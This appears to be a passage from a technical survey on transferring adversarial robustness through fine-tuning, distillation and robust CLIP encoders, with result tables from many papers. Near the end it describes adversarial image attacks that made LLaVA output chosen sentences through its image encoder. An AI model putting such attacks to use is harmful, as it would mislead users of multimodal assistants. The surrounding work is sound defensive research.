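| 0.0025 | 81.9% | 15.4% |
| 0.005 | 79.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.01 | 77.7% | 17.6% |
| 0.1 | 73.4% | 18.6% |
| Frozen representation | 72.1% | 17.7% |

With a penalty strength of 0.005, the network had the same robust accuracy as one with a frozen representation and was 7 points more accurate on clean images. The penalty recovers much of the clean accuracy lost by freezing but adds hardly any robustness. It compares representations only on clean images, so the loss does not directly stop an attack from changing them. Robustness survives anyway, which suggests that the weights stay close enough to the robust ones to preserve it.

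Shafahi and colleagues also used the penalty without changing the task. Fine-tuning the robust CIFAR-100 network on clean CIFAR-100 images raised its clean accuracy from 59.9% to 61.7% and its accuracy under PGD from 22.8% to 23.4%.

### A new classifier on the same robust features

Carletti and colleagues doubted that a robust representation guarantees a robust classifier. They froze the representations of networks trained with ℓ2 budgets and fitted a new linear classifier for 15 epochs on clean images from the original task. They then attacked each network with 20 PGD steps, using the same budget it was trained with. The table shows accuracy before and after they replaced the classifier.

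| Network | ℓ2 budget | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.5 | 88.34% → 88.78% | 68.30% → 67.16% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1 | 80.14% → 82.53% | 51.44% → 46.77% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 3 | 59.25% → 67.69% | 22.85% → 8.71% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.5 | 63.68% → 64.16% | 36.07% → 36.67% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1 | 57.97% → 57.60% | 22.50% → 21.44% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 3 | 37.41% → 46.03% | 9.54% → 4.05% |
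| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3 | 62.83% → 64.06% | 38.94% → 34.53% |

In most of the networks, robust accuracy fell by more points than clean accuracy rose. The main exceptions were the CIFAR-100 networks with budgets of 3 and 4, which had little robust accuracy to begin with and lost more than half of it.

The same frozen representation can support both a robust and a fragile classifier. Suppose the representation has two entries, each averaging +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with independent noise. An attacker can shift the first entry by 0.5 and the second by 2. A classifier that uses only the first entry has an average margin of 1, which an attack reduces to 0.5, so its answer stays correct. A classifier that adds the two entries is more accurate on clean images because the noise partly cancels. Its average margin is 2, but an attacker can shift the sum by 2.5 and reverse the answer.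 Adversarial training favours the first classifier, while refitting on clean images favours the second.

This agrees with Terzi and colleagues' view that robust networks keep information their classifiers do not use. It is less clear why adversarial training leaves fragile entries in the representation. Carletti and colleagues suggest that attacks early in training may be too weak to be informative, and that this could leave the network stuck at a poor solution.

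The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Carletti and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network with a budget of 1 started with nearly the same clean and robust accuracy as Shafahi and colleagues' network, and it lost only about one point of robustness. The large losses occurred at ℓ2 budgets of 2 to 4, which are four to eight times the common CIFAR-10 budget. The results still conflict slightly on CIFAR-10, where Carletti and colleagues' network with a budget of 1 lost 4.7 points and Mądry and colleagues' network lost none. These two networks differ in architecture and attack norm, and either could explain the conflict. Neither team ran AutoAttack.

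### A bound from the sensitivity of the representation

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved a limit on how much robustness a new classifier can lose. Their network computes Wg(x), where g(x) is the representation and each row w_k of the matrix W gives the weights for one class. For cross-entropy loss and any set of n labelled images,

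$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(x_i+\delta)-L(x_i)\Big] \;\le\; 2\max_k\|w_k\|_2\;\cdot\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big\|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\big\|_2$$

The left side is the average rise in the loss under attack. The last factor on the right is the average distance that an attack can move the representation. Nern and colleagues call this average the adversarial sensitivity score. It requires no labels, so engineers can compute it before training a classifier.

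The bound requires a linear final classifier and a loss that changes at a limited rate as the class scores change. The factor 2 is that limit for cross-entropy. Extending the result from n images to the whole data distribution also requires a bounded loss and independently drawn images, and adds a term for sampling error. The bound holds however the network was trained, but fine-tuning changes g, so the score must be recomputed afterwards.

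In practice, the bound is loose. For a robust CIFAR-100 network with a new CIFAR-10 classifier, the largest row of W had length 4.4 and the sensitivity score was 0.98. The loss could therefore rise by at most about 8.6, but it rose by 0.74. Nern and colleagues also see the bound as a reason to keep the classifier's weights small. With a penalty on the weights, the rise in the loss fell to 0.46. That alone does not prove greater robustness, because halving all the weights would halve the bound without changing any predictions.

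A second theorem concerns single predictions. An attack cannot change the predicted class y if, for every allowed δ,

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2 \;\le\; \min_{j\neq y}\frac{f_y(x)-f_j(x)}{\|w_y-w_j\|_2}$$

where f_j is the score for class j. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the two-entry example, an attack can move the representation by √(0.5² + 2²), or about 2.06. That exceeds the robust classifier's margin of 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee, although the classifier is robust on a typical image. The theorem considers how far the representation moves and ignores the direction. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, only 13.4% of test images met the condition, while 42.2% were classified correctly under attack.

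Despite this looseness, the sensitivity score was useful for identifying where frozen features would lose robustness. A robust ImageNet network had a score of 1.27 on ImageNet and 2.75 on photographs of natural scenes, where its robust accuracy was 85.3% against attacks with a budget of only 1/255. At the same budget, its robust accuracy was about 16% on CIFAR-10, where the score was 15.7, and 0% on Fashion-MNIST, where the score was 53.2. The CIFAR-10 result is hard to reconcile with the 22.7% that Shafahi and colleagues measured at 5/255 with frozen features from a different ImageNet network.

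### Full fine-tuning on clean images

Nern and colleagues also compared frozen features with full-network fine-tuning. At a perturbation size of 8/255, fine-tuning reduced the CIFAR-100 network's robust accuracy from 42.2% to 3.9% on CIFAR-10, from 56.8% to 7.5% on natural scenes and from 56.2% to 40% on Fashion-MNIST. Clean accuracy rose by 11 to 23 points. The sensitivity score for CIFAR-10 rose from 0.98 to 8.93, so the representation itself had become easier to attack. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) hypothesizes that networks pick up non-robust features as they fit a new task more closely, which would explain the loss of robustness.

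Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, found the same loss in vision transformers. They started from a Swin transformer adversarially trained on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255 and attacked the reused network with 10 PGD steps at 8/255. After training on clean images from Caltech-256, robust accuracy was 47.1% with a new classifier on frozen features and 0.2% with full fine-tuning. Clean accuracy was only slightly higher with full fine-tuning, at 87.9% compared with 85.0%. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 21.9% with frozen features and 0.9% after fine-tuning.

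By contrast, Nern and colleagues' ImageNet network was more robust to the 1/255 attack on CIFAR-10 after full fine-tuning (38.4%) than with frozen features (15.8%). Training the classifier first and then the whole network gave 44.5%. Freezing preserves little robustness if the frozen representation is already very sensitive on the new images. The comparison includes no fine-tuned standard network, so it is unclear how much of the 38.4% came from the robust weights.

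### Adversarial training on the new task

Engineers with the resources can also train on attacked images from the new task. For the robust Swin network on Caltech-256, this raised the robust accuracy of full fine-tuning from 0.2% to 49.1%. Training only the classifier on attacked images reached 54.5%, though the frozen features had already provided most of that. On CIFAR-10, this approach reached only 37.3%, compared with 59.1% for full fine-tuning. Hua and colleagues explain the difference by how well the ImageNet features fit the new task. Across five datasets, the better frozen features did in ordinary transfer relative to full fine-tuning, the better they did in adversarial transfer, with a correlation of about 0.90.

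Shafahi and colleagues' penalty does not help much in this setting. In *TWINS*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) added it when adversarially fine-tuning a robust ImageNet ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, it improved neither clean nor robust accuracy, and on Caltech-256 it slightly raised clean accuracy but reduced robustness. Liu and colleagues suspect that the penalty keeps the network too close to its old representation.

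TWINS, an alternative fine-tuning method, preserves only the ImageNet means and standard deviations in the batch normalisation layers. It uses two copies of the network that share all other weights, and each processes half of every batch of attacked images. The first copy normalises activations with the preserved statistics, while the second uses statistics from the current batch and becomes the finished network. Compared with ordinary adversarial fine-tuning, TWINS raised average accuracy over five datasets by 2.2 points on clean images and 1.2 points under AutoAttack. Robust accuracy fell slightly on Caltech-256 and a dataset of bird species.

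Replacing the old statistics with means of 0 and standard deviations of 1 reduced the benefit, which suggests that the old statistics carry useful information. But this version still beat ordinary adversarial fine-tuning on some datasets. Liu and colleagues attribute that part of the gain to larger, steadier weight updates.

Adversarial fine-tuning usually starts with a random classifier. Robust Linear Initialization (RoLI), a method from Hua and colleagues, instead first trains the classifier against attacks while the representation is frozen, then fine-tunes the network against attacks. With full fine-tuning, RoLI raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.3% to 57.0% across five datasets, for perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on larger photographs.

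Much of that average comes from Stanford Dogs, where accuracy rose from 42.5% to 73.5%. The average gain on the other four datasets was about 3 points. On Stanford Dogs, the frozen network with an adversarially trained classifier had already reached 73.5%, so the fine-tuning stage added nothing. The dataset's images also come from ImageNet, so the task was similar to the source network's original training.

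### Whether the starting network must be robust

Liu and colleagues call robust pre-training "indispensable to downstream robustness", but their results and those of Hua and colleagues support a weaker claim. The table shows accuracy under 10-step PGD at 8/255 after adversarial training on the new task.

| New task and network | Layers trained | Standard start | Robust start |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ViT | All | 50.45% | 51.62% |
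| CIFAR-10, Swin | All | 51.79% | 59.12% |
| Caltech-256, Swin | All | 34.77% | 49.13% |
| Caltech-256, ResNet-50 | All | 39.86% | 48.37% |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | All | 19.68% | 26.60% |
| CIFAR-10, Swin | Classifier only | 1.62% | 37.30% |
| Caltech-256, Swin | Classifier only | 0.60% | 54.47% |

Starting from robust weights always helped, but a standard network also became fairly robust when all its layers were trainable. For ViT, a plain vision transformer, robust weights added only about one point on CIFAR-10. When only the classifier was trainable, robust weights were necessary, as one would expect, because a linear classifier can do little with a representation in which every useful entry is easy to attack. Pretraining on more data did not make up for starting from standard weights. CLIP, which was trained on a much larger collection of images and text, reached only 5.3% on Caltech-256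 after full adversarial fine-tuning, compared with 25.9% for the standard ImageNet ViT.

Some of the disadvantage of standard networks may come from the training procedure. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial fine-tuning delays learning of the new task. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, accuracy on clean validation images stayed below 5% for about 10 epochs on Caltech-256, 25 on a dataset of cars and more than 30 on a dataset of aircraft. Longer delays came with lower final accuracy. They therefore raised the budget steadily from zero and used the full budget only in the last epochs.

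With this schedule and a final budget of 4/255, a standard Swin network's clean accuracy on aircraft rose from 7.7% to 73.8%, and its robust accuracy from 4.8% to 32.0%. Elsewhere, the schedule mainly helped clean accuracy. On Caltech-256 at 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 68.9% to 80.3%, while robust accuracy barely changed, from 38.1% to 38.7%. On dogs, robust accuracy fell from 11.1% to 8.7%. Ngnawé and colleagues prefer to judge the schedule by average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target, and it consistently did better by this measure. This average includes clean accuracy, so it can rise even if robustness at the target budget falls.

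Without a schedule, Hua and colleagues' robust Swin network reached 49.1% robust accuracy on Caltech-256 at the same budget, and 77.4% clean accuracy. Starting from a robust network therefore still seems to give more robustness, although the two teams' training settings differ. A fair test would use the same schedule for standard and robust starting networks.

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) aims to tune a standard network once so that it resists attacks on many new tasks without losing clean accuracy. Its attacker computes adversarial examples on the public pre-trained network and uses them against the finished classifiers. These attacks are easier to resist than white-box attacks on the classifiers themselves, so success against them would not be comparable with the results below.

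The last table gives the robust accuracy remaining on the new task, or on the original task for Carletti and colleagues. All starting networks were robust unless otherwise noted, and budgets are ℓ∞ unless marked ℓ2.

| Study and task | Frozen | Training images | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | All but classifier | Clean | PGD, 8/255 | 17.7% |
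| Same, with penalty of 0.005 | Nothing | Clean | PGD, 8/255 | 17.6% |
| Same, with almost no penalty | Nothing | Clean | PGD, 8/255 | 0.6% |
| Carletti and colleagues, CIFAR-10, budget 1 | All but classifier | Clean | PGD, ℓ2, 1 | 46.8% (from 51.4%) |
| Same, budget 3 | All but classifier | Clean | PGD, ℓ2, 3 | 8.7% (from 22.9%) |
| Nern and colleagues, CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | All but classifier | Clean | PGD, 8/255 | 42.2% |
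| Same | Nothing | Clean | PGD, 8/255 | 3.9% |
| Hua and colleagues, ImageNet to Caltech-256, Swin | All but classifier | Clean | PGD, 8/255 | 47.1% |
| Same | Nothing | Clean | PGD, 8/255 | 0.2% |
| Same | All but classifier | Attacked | PGD, 8/255 | 54.5% |
| Same | Nothing | Attacked | PGD, 8/255 | 49.1% |
| Same, standard start | Nothing | Attacked | PGD, 8/255 | 34.8% |
| Liu and colleagues, ImageNet to Caltech-256, TWINS | Nothing | Attacked | AutoAttack, 8/255 | 43.7% |
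| Ngnawé and colleagues, Caltech-256, Swin, standard start | Nothing | Clean, then attacked | 8/255 | 38.7% |

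## Learning from a robust teacher's outputs and features

Fine-tuning a robust network keeps its architecture. Distillation allows a different architecture because a new network, the student, learns to imitate the trained network, the teacher, without taking over its weights. The student can match the teacher's outputs (its class probabilities) or its hidden features.

If the student trains only on clean images, any robustness it gains over a standard network comes from the teacher. If it also trains on adversarial examples, it would become fairly robust without a teacher, so only the gain beyond ordinary adversarial training counts as transfer.

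### Matching outputs on clean images

A teacher's probabilities contain more information than a label, because they include a probability for each wrong class. To make this information easier to learn, distillation divides the class scores by a number t, called the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. The scores (6, 3, 0) normally give probabilities of about 95%, 5% and 0.2%, but with t = 3 they give about 67%, 24% and 9%.

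Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, trained students on clean images with the loss

$$\alpha t^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S^t(x)\,\|\,T^t(x)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,L(\theta,x,y)$$

Sᵗ and Tᵗ are the student's and teacher's output probabilities at temperature t. α divides the weight between the teacher and the true label, and t² compensates for the smaller gradients at high temperatures. The main experiments used α = 1, so the students learned from the teacher alone.

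The table gives accuracy on clean images and under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. MobileNetV2 is a small network designed for phones, and WideResNet is a much larger one. The dataset is CIFAR-10 except in the last row.

| Teacher and student | Teacher, clean | Teacher, PGD | Student, clean | Student, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2 | 94.8% | 0.0% | 93.5% | 0.0% |
| Robust ResNet-18 to ResNet-18 | 76.5% | 44.5% | 76.1% | 40.1% |
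| Robust ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2 | 76.5% | 44.5% | 76.9% | 38.2% |
| Robust WideResNet to MobileNetV2 | 84.4% | 45.8% | 92.5% | 5.5% |
| WideResNet trained with TRADES to MobileNetV2 | 84.9% | 56.6% | 85.6% | 21.7% |
| CIFAR-100, robust WideResNet to MobileNetV2 | 59.9% | 28.4% | 25.5% | 1.3% |

Students kept most of the robust ResNet-18's robustness but lost most of the WideResNets'. This may be because a large teacher can fit its training images so closely that its probabilities add little to the labels. The student in the fourth row was 8 points more accurate than its teacher on clean images, so it seems to have learned roughly what it would have from ordinary labels. Giving the true labels even a small weight had a similar effect. With the ResNet-18 teacher, lowering α from 1 to 0.95 raised MobileNetV2's clean accuracy to 91.6% and cut its robust accuracy from 38.2% to 9.7%.

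Some of the apparent robustness may also be gradient masking. Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching*, repeated the experiment with a ResNet-50 student, a temperature of 30 and an ℓ2 budget of 1. The student seemed robust when they attacked it in the usual way, but when they divided its scores by 30 first, its robust accuracy fell to 2.8% with a ResNet-18 teacher and 20.9% with a VGG-11 teacher.

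Dividing all the scores by 30 doesn't change any prediction, but it helps the attacker. Suppose the student learns to score two classes 60 points apart. At temperature 30, their probabilities are 88% and 12%. At temperature 1, the same gap gives the wrong class a probability of about 10⁻²⁶, which masks the gradients as in the overconfident networks of Tsilivis and colleagues.

This can't explain all of the original result, because Goldblum and colleagues also trained a student at temperature 1, and it kept 35.4% accuracy under PGD. But a student with well-scaled scores can still mask its gradients in other ways, and nobody has reported AutoAttack results for the temperature-1 student.

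### Matching outputs under attack

Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD), the main method of Goldblum and colleagues, shows the student attacked images while the teacher sees the clean originals:

$$\alpha t^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S^t(x+\delta)\,\|\,T^t(x)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,L(\theta,x,y)$$

For each batch, PGD finds a perturbation δ that raises the student's cross-entropy loss. The student is then trained to match, on the attacked image, the teacher's probabilities for the clean image. This is adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the label. It took about as long as standard adversarial training, at 41 hours for MobileNetV2, compared with 5 hours for distillation on clean images.

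Here are the results for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, again under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255:

| Training | Teacher, PGD | Student, clean | Student, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no teacher | – | 80.5% | 46.9% |
| ARD, standard ResNet-18 teacher | 0.0% | 84.2% | 44.6% |
| ARD, robust ResNet-18 teacher | 44.5% | 79.5% | 50.2% |
| ARD, WideResNet teacher trained with TRADES | 56.6% | 82.6% | 50.4% |

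A teacher with no robustness produced a student with 44.6% robust accuracy, so most of the robustness comes from training the student on attacks. With a robust teacher, the student's robust accuracy was about 6 points higher than that, and about 3 points higher than with ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, where clean distillation had failed, ARD raised MobileNetV2's robust accuracy from 22.8% to 27.6%, just below the teacher's 28.4%.

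The WideResNet was 12 points more robust than the ResNet-18, yet its student was only 0.2 points better. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) offers a theory of why strong teachers can disappoint. Some training images are "robustly unlearnable", meaning that the student lacks the capacity to classify them correctly under attack. If the teacher is confident about these images, the student can match it only by memorising noise, which eventually overwhelms the useful signal. An uncertain teacher puts less pressure on the student to memorise. Lee and Chung measured a teacher's uncertainty on these images by the entropy of its predictions, and found that it was a strong indicator of the student's robustness. Whether this explains the WideResNet result is unknown, since the two teachers also differed in architecture and training.

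### Robust Representation Matching

Vaishnavi and colleagues wanted to avoid attacks while training the student. Their method, Robust Representation Matching (RRM), compares the representations just before the final classifiers:

$$\lambda\,L(\theta,x,y) + L_R\big(g_S(x),\,g_T(x)\big)$$

L_R compares the student's representation, g_S(x), with the teacher's, g_T(x). On CIFAR-10 it depends on the cosine of the angle between them, and on Restricted ImageNet it is their ℓ2 distance. Training uses only clean images, and the teacher's weights stay fixed. The label loss has a small weight λ, 0.005 in the main experiment, but λ can't be zero because only the label loss trains the student's final classifier.

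The two networks may have different architectures as long as their representations have the same length. ResNet-50 has 2,048 entries before its classifier, while VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have 512, so the team added a layer to ResNet-50 that reduces its entries to 512.

The table shows results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under an attack with 50 steps and ten restarts of AutoPGD, one of the PGD versions in AutoAttack. "Fast" adversarial training uses lower numerical precision and a different learning-rate schedule. "Free" adversarial training uses each gradient computation for both the attack and the weight update.

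| Training | Clean | AutoPGD | Minutes | Minutes with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.5% | 48.4% | 1,808 | – |
| Adversarial, fast | 83.7% | 50.5% | 193 | – |
| Adversarial, free | 77.7% | 45.2% | 58 | – |
| RRM, VGG-11 teacher | 76.2% | 49.3% | 30 | 58 |
| RRM, ResNet-18 teacher | 80.3% | 48.7% | 32 | 92 |

RRM was nearly 60 times faster than the slowest method, but that comparison overstates its advantage because RRM used the same shortcuts as fast adversarial training. Compared with fast adversarial training, RRM took about a sixth of the time with an existing teacher, and between a third and a half if the teacher had to be trained first. RRM therefore saves the most time when one teacher is used to train many students. But its clean accuracy was 3 to 8 points lower than that of fast adversarial training.

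The ResNet-18 teacher had a robust accuracy of 51.3%, slightly above its student's. The VGG-11 teacher had 44.1%, and its student appeared 5 points more robust, even though the student was tested with a longer attack. A result like this should be checked with a second kind of attack, but Vaishnavi and colleagues used only AutoPGD with the cross-entropy loss.

They also compared RRM with the robust dataset of Ilyas and colleagues, which uses the same layer of a robust network to rebuild the training images. Under attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 1, ResNet-50s trained on the rebuilt images kept about 1% accuracy. RRM students kept 47.2% with a VGG-11 teacher and 46.2% with a ResNet-18 teacher, while the teachers kept 46.1% and 49.0%, respectively. Matching the representation directly preserved far more robustness than training on images rebuilt from it.

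The RRM loss, like the feature-preserving penalty of Shafahi and colleagues, compares representations only on clean images, but their network started with robust weights, whereas an RRM student starts with random ones. Vaishnavi and colleagues argue that an accurate teacher's outputs resemble the labels, while its representation retains more of what it has learned. That explains why features are better targets than outputs, but it remains unclear why a student that matches them on clean images also resists attack.

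Students much simpler than the teacher were less robust. With a ResNet-50 teacher at 48.7% robust accuracy under the ℓ2 attack, robust accuracy was 47.5% for a ResNet-50 student, 40.6% for ResNet-18, 28.0% for VGG-19 and 23.7% for VGG-11. Both VGG networks can be more robust than this, since adversarial training brought them to about 46%. Vaishnavi and colleagues suspect that simple networks cannot compute the features of complex ones.

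A simple teacher can also limit the accuracy of a complex student. On Restricted ImageNet, with an ℓ2 budget of 3, an AlexNet teacher had 87.7% clean and 75.2% robust accuracy. Its ResNet-50 student reached 88.2% and 67.9%, compared with 95.5% and 84.4% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Training the student took 14 hours, or 47 including the teacher, compared with 254 for the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

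Robustness also seems to transfer between more dissimilar architectures. *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021) reports that distillation combined with gradient matching transferred robustness from an adversarially trained ResNet to a pre-trained vision transformer without loss of clean accuracy.

### Matching channel maps with MixACM

Awais, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *MixACM*, match features at several depths of a convolutional network. For each channel, they take the largest activation anywhere in the feature map and discard its position. The resulting vector a, with one number per channel, shows how strongly the image activates each channel of a block of layers. The loss for that block is

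$$\left\|\frac{a^{T}}{\|a^{T}\|_2}-\frac{a^{S}}{\|a^{S}\|_2}\right\|_2^2$$

where T marks the teacher and S the student. Dividing by the length removes differences in scale. If a block has two channels with maxima of 3 and 4 in the teacher and 6 and 8 in the student, the loss is zero. If the student has 4 and 3, the loss is 0.08.

The choice of channels is based on earlier work by Bai and colleagues, who found that adversarial examples often activate channels that natural images rarely activate, and that adversarial training reduces this difference. MixACM is meant to pass on the robust pattern without using attacks.

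The method also trains on mixup images, which are weighted averages of two training images, with labels averaged in the same proportion. Awais and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions, including two classes and the logistic loss, the loss on mixup images is an upper limit on the loss under attack. This is a reason to expect that training on mixtures gives some robustness, although the experiments use more classes and a different loss.

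The full loss adds output matching at a temperature of 10. To find out which part of the loss matters, the team trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with different combinations of the parts and attacked it at 8/255. A dash means they reported no AutoAttack result.

| What the student matches | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 89.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Channel maps only | 92.9% | 48.4% | – |
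| Channel maps and outputs | 91.2% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
| Channel maps, with mixup | 92.5% | 52.3% | – |
| Channel maps and outputs, with mixup | 90.8% | 56.7% | 53.9% |

Most of the student's robustness came from the channel maps, and outputs alone transferred none. The AutoAttack results make this the strongest evidence that a student can inherit robustness without training on adversarial examples. In a related test with a smaller WideResNet, accuracy was 60.2% under Square Attack and 43.7% under the version of PGD in AutoAttack that uses score differences. If the network's gradients had been masked, Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, would probably have lowered accuracy further.

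Matching features from the middle of the network helped most. When the student was trained to match the feature maps of only one block, its accuracy under PGD was 17.2% for an early block, 39.4% for a middle block and 33.1% for a late block. RRM uses only the last hidden layer, so it may transfer less robustness than it could, though the two methods also differ in how they compare features.

On ImageNet, Awais and colleagues used a robust ResNet-50 from Salman and colleagues as the teacher. The student reached 59.6% clean accuracy and 31.4% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack at 4/255, close to the 60.2% and 31.8% of free adversarial training. Stronger augmentation raised the student's accuracies to 62.1% and 33.6%.

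Very small students failed to become robust, as they did with RRM. A narrow ten-layer network, about 0.2% of its teacher's size, reached 66.7% clean accuracy but only 1.2% under PGD. The same network reached 38.9% under PGD with adversarial training, so it had enough capacity to be fairly robust.

### Robust CLIP and the standard teacher

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector called an embedding. Training on 400 million image-text pairs brings the embeddings of matching images and texts close together. To classify a picture without further training, CLIP compares its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. Many language models that accept pictures, such as LLaVA, use CLIP's image encoder with frozen weights, so an attack on the encoder can also mislead the language model.

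Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, reverse the usual arrangement: the teacher is the standard encoder φ₀, and the student is a copy φ that starts from the same weights. Their method, FARE, trains the copy on attacked images with the loss

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2$$

PGD searches for the perturbation that moves the embedding farthest from the original, and training moves the perturbed embedding back toward the original. The loss needs no labels or text. The student's robustness comes from the attacks, as it did in ARD with a standard teacher. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's embeddings so that LLaVA and other systems can use the robust encoder without retraining.

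TeCoA, an earlier method by Mao and colleagues (2023), applies ordinary adversarial training to CLIP's classification of ImageNet pictures. This can distort the embeddings of images outside ImageNet's classes. It also leaves the length of the embedding unconstrained, because CLIP's classifications depend only on direction. LLaVA, however, uses the full vector. FARE limits both kinds of change. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if an image's embedding has length r and fine-tuning moves it by a distance d, its cosine similarity with any text embedding changes by at most 2d/r. With r = 10 and d = 0.5, for example, the cosine similarity changes by at most 0.1.

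Fine-tuning a large CLIP encoder for two epochs on ImageNet took about 0.2% of the compute used for CLIP's original training. The table gives average accuracy on 13 other datasets, with robustness tested using the first two attacks of AutoAttack.

| Encoder and training budget | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
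| FARE, 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE preserved about 7 points more clean accuracy than TeCoA at each training budget, but at the larger budget its accuracy was still 12 points below the original model's. The change at that budget varied by dataset. Accuracy fell from 62.6% to 18.3% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, but rose slightly on Caltech-101.

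FARE's half-point lead at 4/255 comes almost entirely from PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images on which both encoders performed at chance even without an attack. Without PCAM, both encoders average 31%. On ImageNet, whose labels TeCoA used in training, TeCoA was more robust, at 44.3% compared with 33.3% for FARE.

The robustness carried over to LLaVA. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make it output each of six chosen sentences from 25 pictures, using 10,000 attack steps and a budget of 4/255. The attack always succeeded with the original encoder and never with the FARE or TeCoA encoder trained at that budget. On CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions, LLaVA's captions for clean pictures scored 115.5 with the original encoder, 102.4 with FARE and 88.3 with TeCoA. A different attack, meant to ruin the captions, lowered these scores to 3.1, 40.9 and 35.3, so the captions became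 much worse even with the robust encoders.

### Human judgements and inverted embeddings

Goldblum, Vaishnavi and Awais each measured accuracy in their distillation experiments, and Goldblum and Vaishnavi also measured training time. None of them tested whether people could recognise the student networks' features or whether the gradients or activations became sparser. *Robust CLIP* also focuses on performance and resistance to attack.

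In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) compared robust encoders with human judgements from NIGHTS, a dataset in which people chose which of two pictures looked more like a reference picture. An encoder's output matches a person's choice when the chosen picture's embedding is closer to the reference's than the other picture's is. Random guessing would match half the time.

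A small CLIP transformer agreed with people on 85.1% of the choices. After fine-tuning at 4/255, agreement rose to 91.1% with FARE and 91.0% with TeCoA. For the larger encoder, it rose from 81.7% to 87.2% with FARE and 89.1% with TeCoA. DINO, an image encoder trained without text, gained less from FARE, rising from 90.2% to 90.9%. When the team attacked the reference picture at 4/255, agreement fell to 0.0% for the small standard CLIP encoder but only to 71.8% for its FARE version.

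Unlike AligNet, FARE increased agreement with people without using their judgements. The attacks must be responsible for this gain, because without them the FARE loss would start at zero and training would not change the encoder. TeCoA also learns from ImageNet's labels, so any gain it shows would not have to come from the attacks.

Croce and colleagues also inverted the embeddings of photographs, starting from a grey image. The standard encoder produced noise, while the FARE encoder produced a picture with the right content. Inverting caption embeddings gave pictures of what the captions described, including famous people and paintings. Readers have to judge these examples by eye, unlike the comparison on NIGHTS.

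FARE trains its encoder to keep the standard encoder's embeddings of natural images, so whether an inversion is recognisable must depend largely on how an encoder treats the unnatural images that the search passes through. The same training objective suggests a limit on what a student can learn by matching features on clean images only. If FARE preserved every clean embedding exactly, an RRM student would get the same targets from the robust encoder as from the standard one, and could not learn the difference between them. Nobody has tested how much of a real FARE encoder's robustness RRM could transfer.

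*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) brings text back into the fine-tuning of the image encoder to improve on both TeCoA's class phrases and FARE's text-free loss.

Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, apply FARE's idea to the text encoder with a method called LEAF. The attack changes one character of a caption. It tries a space at 50 random positions, keeps the most damaging position, then tries 50 random characters there. The text encoder learns to give the altered caption the same embedding the original caption had before fine-tuning. On news articles with one changed character, accuracy rose from 44.5% to 63.3%. During training, the attack must not create new English words, or the encoder learns to ignore real differences in meaning. Without this rule, ImageNet accuracy fell to 65.5%, compared with 74.7% before the text encoder was fine-tuned.

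Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried to recover captions from their embeddings, and recovered more of the original text with the robust encoder. They therefore call this encoder more interpretable, but they measured how much text an optimiser could recover, not whether people could interpret the encoder's features.
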